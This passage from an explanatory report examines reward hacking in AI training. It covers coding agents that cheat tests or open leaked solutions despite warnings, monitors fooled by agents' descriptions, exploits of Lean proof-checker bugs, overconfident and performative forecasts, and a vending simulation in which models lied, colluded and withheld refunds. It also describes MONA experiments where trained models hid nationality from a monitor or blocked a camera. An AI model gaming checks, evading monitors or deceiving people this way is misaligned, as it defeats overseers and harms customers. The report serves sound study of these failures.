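Sealing the rest of the environment also works well against known leaks. Thaman reports that measures such as removing the grader's private files cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points without reducing task success. This was a relative reduction of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had copied the answers from a file not mentioned in the instructions, and it solved the task honestly once the file was removed.

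But the developer has to find each leak, and Composer's caches show how obscure a leak can be. In one of Jain's examples, an agent could not reproduce a bug because the test machine dated from after the fix. The agent inferred that a fix existed and went looking for it. Removing internet access also takes away a tool programmers use in real work. And sealing the environment cannot remove a solution the model remembers from earlier training.

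### Telling the agent not to cheat

Changing the instructions is the easiest fix, but its effect varies widely. On the conflicting algorithm problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose instruction and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and explain any faulty test. o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strict instruction. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%.

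Zhong and colleagues got better results there by letting agents end a task by asking for human help. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss on the original tasks. The option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. It might also work less well in training, because the developer would have to decide how to reward asking for help, as Cursor had to do with clarifying questions.

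Roth and colleagues measured how much an instruction has to reveal before a coding agent opens the solutions and tests for its task. They copied these files for 89 programming tasks into a folder that the agent could open, and used software to record every access. The table shows the share of runs in which each model opened the files.

| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended shortcuts | Avoid information leaks | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
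|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The rates without a warning are hard to interpret as cheating, because a note in the folder explained what the files were for but did not forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to start again without them. The general warning about shortcuts is the most realistic condition, because a developer who knew about a leak would close it. That warning roughly halved the rate for four models but did not work on Gemini. Even when explicitly banned from reading the folder, GLM-5.2 reasoned in one run that the ban might not cover running the programs in it.

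A developer can also have an AI model look for cheats that get past the other measures. Zhong and colleagues' monitors caught 86–89% of cheats on the algorithm problems but only 42–65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. One monitor approved a change that did the opposite of what the task asked, because the agent had described it as backward compatibility. Such a monitor is an AI judge, so if it is added to the reward, the agent can again earn reward through persuasion.

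All these measurements of how instructions affect cheating come from models that had finished training. During training, a model that is warned not to cheat still earns a reward for disobeying whenever a cheat goes undetected. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's study, models trained under strict warnings against cheating became far more misaligned than those given permission to cheat.

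## The Lean proof checker and the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A developer could replace the leap-year function's three tests with a theorem stating that, for every year, the program returns true exactly when the year satisfies the full rule. No valid proof of that theorem exists for a program that recognises only 2024, so an AI system would get no credit for hard-coding that year.

The policy then has to write its proof in a language that a program called a proof checker can read. AI developers mostly use Lean. Leonardo de Moura created it at Microsoft more than a decade ago, and a non-profit, the Lean Focused Research Organisation, now develops it.

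### What the kernel does

People and models write Lean proofs with "tactics", commands that try a standard move such as simplifying an equation or splitting a problem into cases. Lean's software expands the tactics into a much longer proof that spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that proof. The kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions and the rules of logic, as *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) explains for Coq, a similar system. A tactic can be complicated and full of mistakes without doing harm, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof that the tactic produces. Only the kernel has to be correct, which is easier to achieve because it is small.

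This prevents most kinds of influence. Confident comments don't change a proof's steps, and flattery doesn't affect the kernel. Leaving out an awkward step makes the proof invalid, and submitting nothing scores zero, the same as a failed attempt. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) calls proof checkers an ideal reward signal for correctness. A small kernel is the strongest candidate for an insulated source, since the policy can gain only by proving the theorem or by finding a fault in the checking.

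But such a fault could be very damaging. Logicians write "False" for a statement that can't be true, and any statement follows from a proof of it. If a soundness bug lets the kernel accept one proof of False, a policy can use it to "prove" every theorem in its training set. A policy would probably learn this trick fairly easily during training, as happened with the shared wrong answer in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment.

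Checking can also fail outside the kernel. The surrounding software, which reads the file, runs the tactics and reports the outcome, may report success for a proof that the kernel never checked. The formal statement may also fail to express the intended claim, in which case the kernel correctly accepts a proof of the wrong statement.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the missing warning

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes Lean proofs, exploited both the software around Lean and badly written theorem statements. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that in each round of reinforcement learning, the model made 32 attempts at each of 256 theorems, and an attempt earned 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise. Under the training algorithm, GRPO, if only one of the 32 attempts passed, its advantage was √31, or about 5.6, whether the proof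 was genuine or bogus.

Some of the finished model's proofs were bogus. They used a tactic called "apply?", which searches Lean's library for a result that would complete the proof. When it finds none, it fills the gap with a placeholder, and Lean should warn that the proof is incomplete. *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors* (Thomas Zhu, 2025) explains what went wrong in Lean 4.9.0, the version that DeepSeek used. The proofs also contained a technical mismatch that caused an error. Lean didn't display the error because its code assumed that whatever had inserted the placeholder had already reported a problem, but "apply?" had not. Lean then dropped the theorem without any message, so the kernel never checked it. A program that looks only for error messages would therefore accept the proof.

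Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counted at least three affected proofs. One was for a problem in MiniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems, and two were for problems in PutnamBench, which come from a university competition. Ren and colleagues had reported that the 7-billion-parameter version of the model solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the 671-billion-parameter version had not, and presented this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning. The small model often used certain results about the sizes of sets that never appeared in the large model's proofs. Rute found this suspicious because using those results is one way to produce the mismatch.

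Nobody seems to have published a final count. Rute expected the MiniF2F score to fall by only one problem in 244. By 5 May 2025, DeepSeek had sent its PutnamBench proofs to George Tsoukalas, who maintains the benchmark, but he still had to check them. The July 2025 version of DeepSeek's paper still credits the small model with all 13. It is unclear how often training rewarded the trick. The small model's tendency to use those results is what one would expect if training had rewarded the trick, but some of the proofs that use them may be valid.

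Checking that the theorem existed after Lean had processed the file would have exposed the fault. A tool that runs finished theorems through the kernel a second time found nothing wrong, because it had no theorem to check. But a program that Rob Lewis had written to mark students' homework reported that the required theorem was missing. Lean had displayed the error properly since version 4.13.0, so a newer version would have caught these proofs. However, Zhu found a related fault that Lean's developers fixed only in May 2025.

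The badly written statements became known through *ProverBench* (Rute, 2025), a forum discussion of the test set that DeepSeek released with the model. Zhu described a MiniF2F problem whose Lean version wrote the fourth root of 11 as 11 to the power 1/4. Lean treated 1/4 as whole-number division, which rounds down to 0, so the problem's assumption became 1 = 1/5. Anything follows from a false assumption, and DeepSeek's model used this one to "prove" the answer without solving the problem. Kimina-Prover, a rival model, had not found the shortcut.

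Alex Meiburg estimated that about a third of the problems in DeepSeek's test set added axioms, which are assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. One axiom stated that every linear function on pairs of whole numbers has the value 3 at (1, 0), which is false for the function that is always 0. A model can prove anything from that axiom, and no improvement to the kernel would prevent this.

### The Collatz repository

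The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have failed to settle the conjecture for nearly a century.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after the report, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026). The corrected version, Lean 4.32.2, is also dated 28 July.

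Kumar, who co-wrote a different proof checker called Candle, did this on purpose. The case shows that a person working with current AI can find such bugs and combine them. It doesn't show that training leads models to attack a kernel, because no model was rewarded for the disproof.

The disproof needed two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a complicated kind of definition. The other checker, nanoda, did check that part but failed to verify a name in another kind of expression. The disproof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted into the part that Lean's kernel didn't check. The fix for nanoda came about a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean bug, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believed that the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed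 the fix for Lean, suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

The surrounding software failed on DeepSeek's false proofs, which never reached the kernel. That software would have caught the faulty definition in the Collatz disproof, but the disproof bypassed it with a metaprogram, which is code that runs inside Lean and can send definitions straight to the kernel. A developer could block this exploit by rejecting submissions that contain metaprograms. That would limit what a policy can write, since Lean's users write their own tactics as metaprograms, and it would not have stopped the "apply?" proofs, which used only a standard tactic.

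### More bugs in the same summer

In December 2025, Rute (2025) described AI exploitation of Lean's quirks as rare. By the following summer, people were using AI to search for soundness bugs and finding them quickly. Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find one that was fixed on 22 July (Lean, 2026), three days before Kumar published his disproof. Lean's notes for version 4.33.1 (2026), dated 21 August, describe several more.

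One of these bugs affected how the kernel tests whether an expression is a proposition, meaning a statement that one could prove. When the kernel couldn't simplify an expression's type far enough to tell, it treated the expression as a non-proposition instead of rejecting it. nanoda also accepted the resulting proof of False, so a single exploit got past both checkers without combining different bugs.

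Because of another bug, whether the kernel treated two expressions as equal depended on which expressions it had compared earlier. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported it after using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then used it to build two different proofs of False. A third bug was in the runtime, the software that manages memory while Lean runs. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make a counter overflow, corrupt the kernel's memory and use the corruption to prove False.

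The table compares how two other checkers dealt with these bugs. lean4lean is a version of the kernel written in Lean itself.

| Bug in Lean | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a definition (Collatz) | Old version accepted the disproof because of its own bug | Had the same bug |
| Test for propositions | Accepted the false proof | Probably unaffected |
| Equality depending on earlier comparisons | Rejected both false proofs | Not reported |
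| Counter overflow in the runtime | Unaffected | Not reported |

Other proof assistants have similar bugs. A search with Claude in 2026 found seven soundness bugs in Rocq (formerly Coq), and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* describes earlier ones in Isabelle. The software around the kernel can also be attacked. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean displaying its marks of approval beside a nonsensical proof because of a bug in a function that cuts up text.

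As far as anyone has reported, these searches were deliberate. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) attributes the bugs that OpenAI reported to adversarial testing. The only known exploits from a model trained on Lean's verdicts are still DeepSeek's two, and neither attacked the kernel. But a policy with the same skills as the models in these searches could presumably find similar bugs if training rewarded it for doing so. De Moura expects more kernel bugs, and *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) quotes his explanation: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

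### Comparator, extra kernels and verified kernels

Lean's developers recommend Comparator for checking proofs that may be dishonest. Whoever sets the problem supplies a trusted file containing the statement to be proved. Comparator runs the submission in isolation, exports the finished proof as plain data, and checks that it proves the statement in the trusted file. The submission's code never runs in the process that does the checking. Comparator should have stopped DeepSeek's false proofs, because the export would have contained no theorem. It also protected users from Hulin's bug, which required hostile code in the same process as the kernel. But according to Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 (2026), the Collatz bug worked even with Comparator. The bad definition was part of the exported data, so it reached the kernel even though the code was isolated.

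A second kernel helps with such bugs if it doesn't contain the same mistake. A kernel written from scratch is less likely to contain it than a copy. lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its developers copied the original's treatment of those definitions, while nanoda escaped the overflow because it doesn't use Lean's runtime. A presentation by Lean (2026) describes a public "arena" where anyone can submit a kernel and disagreements between kernels expose bugs. The arena also has false proofs that every kernel should reject. For instance, Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* supplies a wrong rule for computing with whole numbers, which gets past any checker that compares the supplied rules with themselves. Tests like this mainly protect against mistakes somebody has already thought of.

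Using an old version of a checker removes much of this protection. The Collatz disproof passed nanoda only because the copy was a week out of date, and Ren and colleagues ran their evaluation on Lean 4.9.0 to match the environment of their previous model. Developers like to keep the same checker version throughout a project so that results stay comparable, but a policy then has more time to find bugs that others have already fixed. A participant in Rute's discussion recommended that laboratories use the safest available checking during training, even if it is slower, because a later audit can't easily undo what the policy has learned.

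The most ambitious defence is a verified kernel, meaning one with a mathematical proof that it accepts only valid proofs. Candle is one, though it checks proofs in a different logic from Lean's. The lean4lean developers want to do the same for Lean but have not finished, and the complicated definitions behind the Collatz bug are among the last missing parts. A verified kernel would rule out most programming errors of the kind found this summer. It would still depend on the hardware and software beneath it, where the counter overflow occurred. It would also depend on the logic being free of contradictions, though that is a much smaller worry than a bug. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* points out that a proof within the logic takes this consistency for granted.

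### A bet on the next false proof

Two specialists in formal verification disagree about how well people will cope with false proofs. In 2026 they bet $256, payable to a charity of the winner's choice, on whether an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result will, within a year, pass Comparator, attract the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, and still take at least 48 hours to expose as flawed. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the statement.

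The specialist betting that this will happen has a background in both security and formal methods. This specialist argues that laboratories have strong financial reasons to train models on Lean, and that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat. As models improve, their cheats should become harder for people to spot. Security also has many examples of attacks that nobody had imagined, including some that exploit the physics of memory chips.

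The opponent, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, agrees that more bugs will turn up and that models will exploit them, but expects experts to notice. Exploits tend to be brittle. For example, anyone who rewrote the bad definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code would get an error at once. Hostile metaprograms need distinctive commands that a text search can find, and experts can examine the exported proof in many ways without running any of the attacker's code. The opponent concedes that this analysis barely covers wrongly formalised statements, and worries about a small exploit hidden in an enormous proof.

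The Collatz disproof supports the second position to some extent. It took three days to diagnose, but reviewers apparently had little trouble seeing that it cheated, and people would be suspicious of a disproof of a famous conjecture anyway. But the bet is about proofs that experts care enough to inspect. One round of DeepSeek's training produced 8,192 attempts (256 × 32), too many for experts to spend two days on each. For training, the opponent's case is useful only where developers can automate it, such as by rewriting every definition as ordinary code and rejecting any proof for which this fails.

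### Who checks the statement

All these defences protect the step from a formal statement to a verdict, but many tasks, such as finding "something cheap around Easter", can't be stated formally. Even within mathematics, some subjects are awkward to express in Lean. When Ren and colleagues formalised problems from four recent American Invitational Mathematics Examination papers, they left out geometry, combinatorics and counting, and kept only 15 of the 60 problems.

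Proving software correct requires a specification, and Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong in use. According to *log who watches the watchers*, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression program, and proved it correct. The main theorem, shown in Lean's presentation, states that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. It doesn't cover damaged or malicious files from other sources. Later testing found two bugs outside the scope of the proofs. One could put the program out of service, which no specification had ruled out, and the other was a memory fault in Lean's runtime.

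In mathematics, people still have to check that the formal statement matches the informal one. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed a month later that the Lean proof did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI said that its models might have found two different proofs. But anyone who trusted the paper because Lean had accepted a proof would have trusted an argument that Lean had not checked.

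Checking the statement takes much less work than checking the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on 20 November 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, too long for any person to read in full. But people can read the theorem and the definitions it relies on, and many will because the problem is so famous.

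Few people will read the statements in a training set with the same care. There may be a great many statements, and language models often write them, as they did some of DeepSeek's. Developers can automatically discard a problem if a prover can derive a contradiction from its assumptions, which would have removed the problem about the fourth root of 11. But a consistent statement that means the wrong thing passes that filter. For example, if the developer forgets the clause about 400 in the leap-year theorem, the correct program has no valid proof, and the policy can earn the reward only with a program that gets the year 2000 wrong.

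## Forecasting models trained on how events turned out

Few claims about the world can be formally proved, but many have answers that become known later. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on such answers, using questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. One test question was whether the highest temperature in London on 16 February would be between 37 and 38°F. A thermometer reading settles that question, so no rater or AI judge has to assess the forecast.

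### A score that rewards honest probabilities

Turtel and colleagues collected 10,000 yes/no questions whose outcomes were already known. For each one, they picked a random date between its opening and its scheduled close, and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model, which had 14 billion parameters, wrote out its reasoning and then a probability *p* that the event would happen. Its reward was the negative of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between forecast and outcome:

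reward = −(*p* − *y*)²

Here *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the event's true probability is *q*, the expected loss is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the squared term is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The model therefore does best by reporting its actual estimate. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

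The model can't influence this source because it can't affect the event it forecasts. London's temperature on a past date stays the same whatever the model writes. The Brier score uses only the final probability in the reply, so confident prose doesn't improve it. Avoiding the question doesn't help either, because a reply without a valid probability gets −1, the same as a forecast that is certain and wrong.

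### Noisy outcomes and overconfident forecasts

Outcomes are accurate, but a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, a forecast of 0.7 is worse than one of 0.6, yet it scores better whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. Its average loss is only 0.01 higher, and that difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 380 such questions.

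This noise does no lasting harm if the algorithm preserves the size of each error. GRPO doesn't, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of just these two forecasts, the division turns any difference between them into advantages of +1 and −1. The forecast of 0.7 gets +1 in 60% of cases and −1 in 40%, an average of +0.2, so training favours it. Without the division, it gets +0.035 or −0.065 in those same cases, an average of −0.005, so training favours the honest forecast.

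Turtel and colleagues observed this effect with ordinary GRPO, where 39.3% of the model's forecasts were within ten points of certainty. One forecast gave a probability of exactly zero that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, but that model sometimes switched to Chinese mid-sentence or produced gibberish. The researchers then added penalties for gibberish and a bonus for well-explained answers. The bonus is easier for the model to influence than the Brier score, since the model could earn it with an explanation that only sounds good.

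*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar distortion on questions with several possible answers. Dividing by the standard deviation made the probabilities worse, but the model's top choice was right about as often as before, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

### How well the forecasters do

For their final version, Turtel and colleagues added 100,000 questions that a language model generated from sources such as news articles. They also switched to ReMax, an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and combined seven forecasts per question. The table shows results on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. Lower is better in both columns, and always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25. Calibration error measures the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

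| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |
| Trained model | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Same model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |

The trained model was slightly but significantly more accurate than o1, which was then a leading model and probably far larger, but it was clearly less accurate than the market. Even so, a simulated one-share bet on every question would have made $52 on a stake of $433, almost all of it from questions where the market's forecast was uncertain.

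Similar training has since worked on larger models. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues improved the Brier score of a 32-billion-parameter model by 27% and halved its calibration error. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, training raised the tournament score of the open model gpt-oss-120b from 38.6 to 45.8, level with the best general models. The choice of scoring rule seems to matter less than using a proper one. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several, and every trained model had a better Brier score than the untrained one.

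Ye and colleagues trained a model to do its own research, using a news archive that showed only articles published by the forecast date. The model forecast the same event on several dates, so 1,028 events yielded 3,965 training tasks. Its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. This version of the score sums the errors on every possible answer, so these figures aren't comparable with those in the table. Most of the gain came from turning evidence into better probabilities. Other models' scores improved by only 0.011 to 0.016 when they forecast from articles found by the trained model instead of the untrained one. The trained model still did worse than the betting crowd.

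### Answers that leak

A model can earn this reward without forecasting if it can learn the answer some other way, such as from a misdated headline that reports the result. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose someone asks in January whether a minister will resign before December. If the question is settled by June, the answer must be yes, so a set of questions settled by June includes only ministers who resigned.

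Turtel and colleagues protected their test set against both problems. They kept only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed, and used OpenAI's o3 to flag headlines that revealed too much. They also made sure that every test forecast was dated after the last training outcome. They describe these checks only for the test set, so the model may have earned some of its training reward from leaks. They showed it each training question only once, in date order, because on a second pass it would already have been trained on later outcomes.

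*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) warns that a model may also have memorized an event from its original training data. Ye and colleagues avoided this by using only events from after their model's release.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) ruled out leaks by asking about events of the next day. Every evening, its agents searched the web and forecast up to 500 events, and the following evening the system collected the results and updated the models. Over eight days, three small models generally became more accurate and better calibrated. But the agents could visit betting sites and copy the market price, which takes no forecasting skill. Since the market price beat every model in the earlier Polymarket test, copying it could well earn more reward than learning to forecast.

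### Forecasts that change the event

Once people act on a model's forecasts, the model can influence the outcomes used to score it. Suppose investors read a model's forecast of whether a start-up will raise the money it needs, and a forecast of *p* makes the probability of success 0.2 + 0.7*p*. The forecast is accurate only if *p* = 0.2 + 0.7*p*, which gives *p* = 0.67. Its expected Brier loss is then 0.67 × 0.33, or 0.22. A forecast of 1 overstates the probability of success, which is then 90%, but its expected loss is only 0.10 because it makes the outcome more predictable. Even a forecast of 0, which leaves the start-up with a 20% chance, scores better than the accurate forecast, with an expected loss of 0.20.

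Researchers call such predictions performative, a term that Perdomo and colleagues (2020) brought into machine learning. Most work on scoring rules assumes predictions aren't performative. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to 1956. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that when predictions are performative, strictly proper scores don't deter forecasters from manipulating events.

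In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast a fixed point if it is still accurate after people have reacted to it, like 0.67 in the example. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty. The best-scoring forecast's error has an upper limit that grows with the forecast's influence on the event. For yes/no questions, a specially designed score can make the error as small as the developer likes if this influence is bounded, but no score can do so when there are three or more possible outcomes.

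In one example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-fulfilling. Under the example's formula for how readers react, predicting a run with certainty gives the lowest expected Brier loss. That forecast makes a run about 95% likely and has an expected loss of 0.054, compared with about 0.078 for the best reassuring forecast. The score favours the forecast that makes the bank's collapse likely because collapse is slightly more predictable than survival.

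Whether training would teach a model to do this depends on how it uses the outcomes. Suppose the developer publishes a forecast of 0.5 for many similar start-ups, then trains the next version on how they do. The start-ups succeed 55% of the time, so the next version forecasts 0.55. The higher forecast raises the success rate to 58.5%, and with more retraining the forecasts approach 0.67. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated retraining of this kind leads to fixed points. Each version learns from outcomes that its forecasts can no longer change, as it would if trained on old Polymarket questions.

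If the system instead publishes its forecast and is then scored on the outcome, it can improve its score by exaggerating. In the start-up example, once a forecast is above 0.375, raising it further improves the score. Live training like that of Han and colleagues removes the risk of leaks, but it would create this incentive if people acted on the forecasts. The incentive would be weaker than the example suggests, because their method scores four forecasts of each question against the same outcome. If one of the four were published, its effect on the event would change all four scores, and GRPO's comparison within the group would cancel much of the benefit.

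### Rewards for bringing users back

Some developers want their model to affect the outcome. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, wanted people to keep returning to Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. Companies like Chai often measure retention as the share of new users who are active on the 30th day. This measurement takes at least 30 days, and every user in the test group has to stay with the same chatbot throughout.

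The researchers therefore trained a reward model on quicker signs of interest, such as whether the user sent another message, asked for a different reply or gave a high star rating. The chatbot drafted several replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30% compared with the same chatbot without the reward model. The researchers used the reward model only to select replies, not for reinforcement learning, so the chatbot itself didn't change.

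Retention is harder to fake than a rating, since the user has to come back. Meta's team valued heart reactions partly because they correlated with users returning. But people may return because a chatbot helps them or because they have come to depend on it, and retention rises either way. Quick signs of retention add further errors. The simplest version counts the last reply in a conversation as a failure, even if it solved the user's problem.

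### A vending machine that made money by lying

Profit has the same weakness, and the harm can fall on people other than the user. Andon Labs, which tests AI models, runs a benchmark in which agents manage simulated vending machines. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent in the current version orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers for a simulated year. In a contest reported in July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines, with instructions to make more money than the others.

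Claude Opus 5 won the simulated vending competition with a record average final balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 invented rival bids when dealing with suppliers and ignored complaints from customers who were owed refunds. GPT-5.6 Sol was the first to propose a minimum price and then undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements (Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, 2026), far more than its rivals. AI Engineer (2026) summarises a talk in which Petersson of Andon Labs described similar collusion and invented offers by agents that nobody had told to misbehave.

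The final balance accurately measured the money. Agents could raise it by misleading suppliers and rivals, so they didn't need to mislead whoever calculated it. An unpaid refund of $3 leaves the balance $3 higher, and the customer's loss doesn't affect the balance unless that customer stops buying. The balance was a test score rather than a training reward, so the contest doesn't show what training on profit would do. But such training would reinforce whatever agents did in the most profitable runs, including the lies.

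### One number for a year of decisions

The final balance also doesn't show which decisions earned the money. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it can make learning extremely slow. If a task has 20 yes/no choices and succeeds only when all 20 are right, an agent that gets feedback on each choice needs at most 20 corrections, while one that learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded may have to try about a million combinations. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that an exponential gap of this kind is unavoidable in some problems.

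Even forecasting models have this problem when they work across several dates. In one version of their system, Ye and colleagues let the model keep a notebook from one forecast date to the next. That version did slightly worse than the one without a notebook, possibly because training rewarded each forecast separately and did not reward notes that improved later forecasts.

Delay makes training harder still. Han and colleagues waited only a day, but about 36% of their questions had no retrievable answer by then, so they discarded those questions. This biases training towards events with quick, well-reported outcomes. Cursor's agent had exploited a similar discard rule by making invalid calls on hard tasks, but a forecaster can't do the same because it has no control over when a website publishes a result.

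Developers of forecasting models can avoid the delay. *OpenForecaster*, a post about another such model, explains that waiting for future events would take weeks, so the developers used past events from after the model's training data ended. This works because the forecasts don't affect the events. A company that trains for retention can't do the same, since old records don't show whether a user would have returned after a different reply. It has to put each new version in front of users and wait. Cursor, which uses kept edits as a quick outcome, can release a version every five hours. At that pace, a 30-day result would describe a model 144 versions old.

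### Approving steps before the outcome is known

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue that rewarding outcomes has a further danger. It can teach an agent plans of several steps that look harmless one at a time and that no overseer would have approved as a whole. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, it gets credit only for

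immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer gives it without seeing what actually happens next. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

In the first MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. An AI judge scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. Suppose the judge gives both thorough and trivial tests a score of 1, and the program then scores 0.6 for passing 60% of the thorough tests or 1 for passing all of the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing with the total, 1.6 or 2.0, and so favours trivial tests. MONA credits it with only the judge's score, which is 1 in both cases. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did learn to write trivial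 tests. Agents trained with MONA earned less reward, but their programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

In the second experiment, a model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the "correct" decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the summary's tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not detect this. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions.

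The third experiment used a simple grid world in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. An agent that planned far enough ahead first blocked the camera that should have ended the task, which let it collect the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed one box and stopped.

The protection works only if approval doesn't depend on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval of each loan summary on the decision that a frozen copy of the model then made, the summaries again contained the hidden nationality. They raise the same objection to ratings given in hindsight.

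MONA would have a mixed effect on the vending machines. Signing a price agreement and then undercutting it takes two steps, and ordinary training would reward the signing for the profit from breaking the deal. Under MONA, the reward for signing would depend only on an overseer's judgment of it at the time. But inventing a rival bid takes a single step, so the overseer would have to notice that the bid was false.

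MONA also reduces performance somewhat. An agent trained this way is unlikely to discover a good plan that its overseers don't understand, such as the 37th move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled expert players at first. A person or an AI model also has to judge every step, so the steps have to be small enough to judge, and the agent can still earn approval by making a step look more promising than it is. Farquhar and colleagues think that today's systems probably don't need MONA, and they recommend better monitoring first. Their experiments used a small model and tasks built to contain a multi-step exploit, so they don't show how much MONA would reduce performance in ordinary work.

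## Kimi K2 and other training runs that combine several sources

None of the sources in the previous cases was both hard to influence and able to judge most of what people ask of an assistant, so developers often combine several. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did this in 2025 with Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion parameters. The company trained K2 partly on problems that a program can check and partly on open-ended requests, for which K2 judged its own answers. It used results on the checkable problems to keep correcting K2's judgement.

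### A judge corrected by checkable tasks

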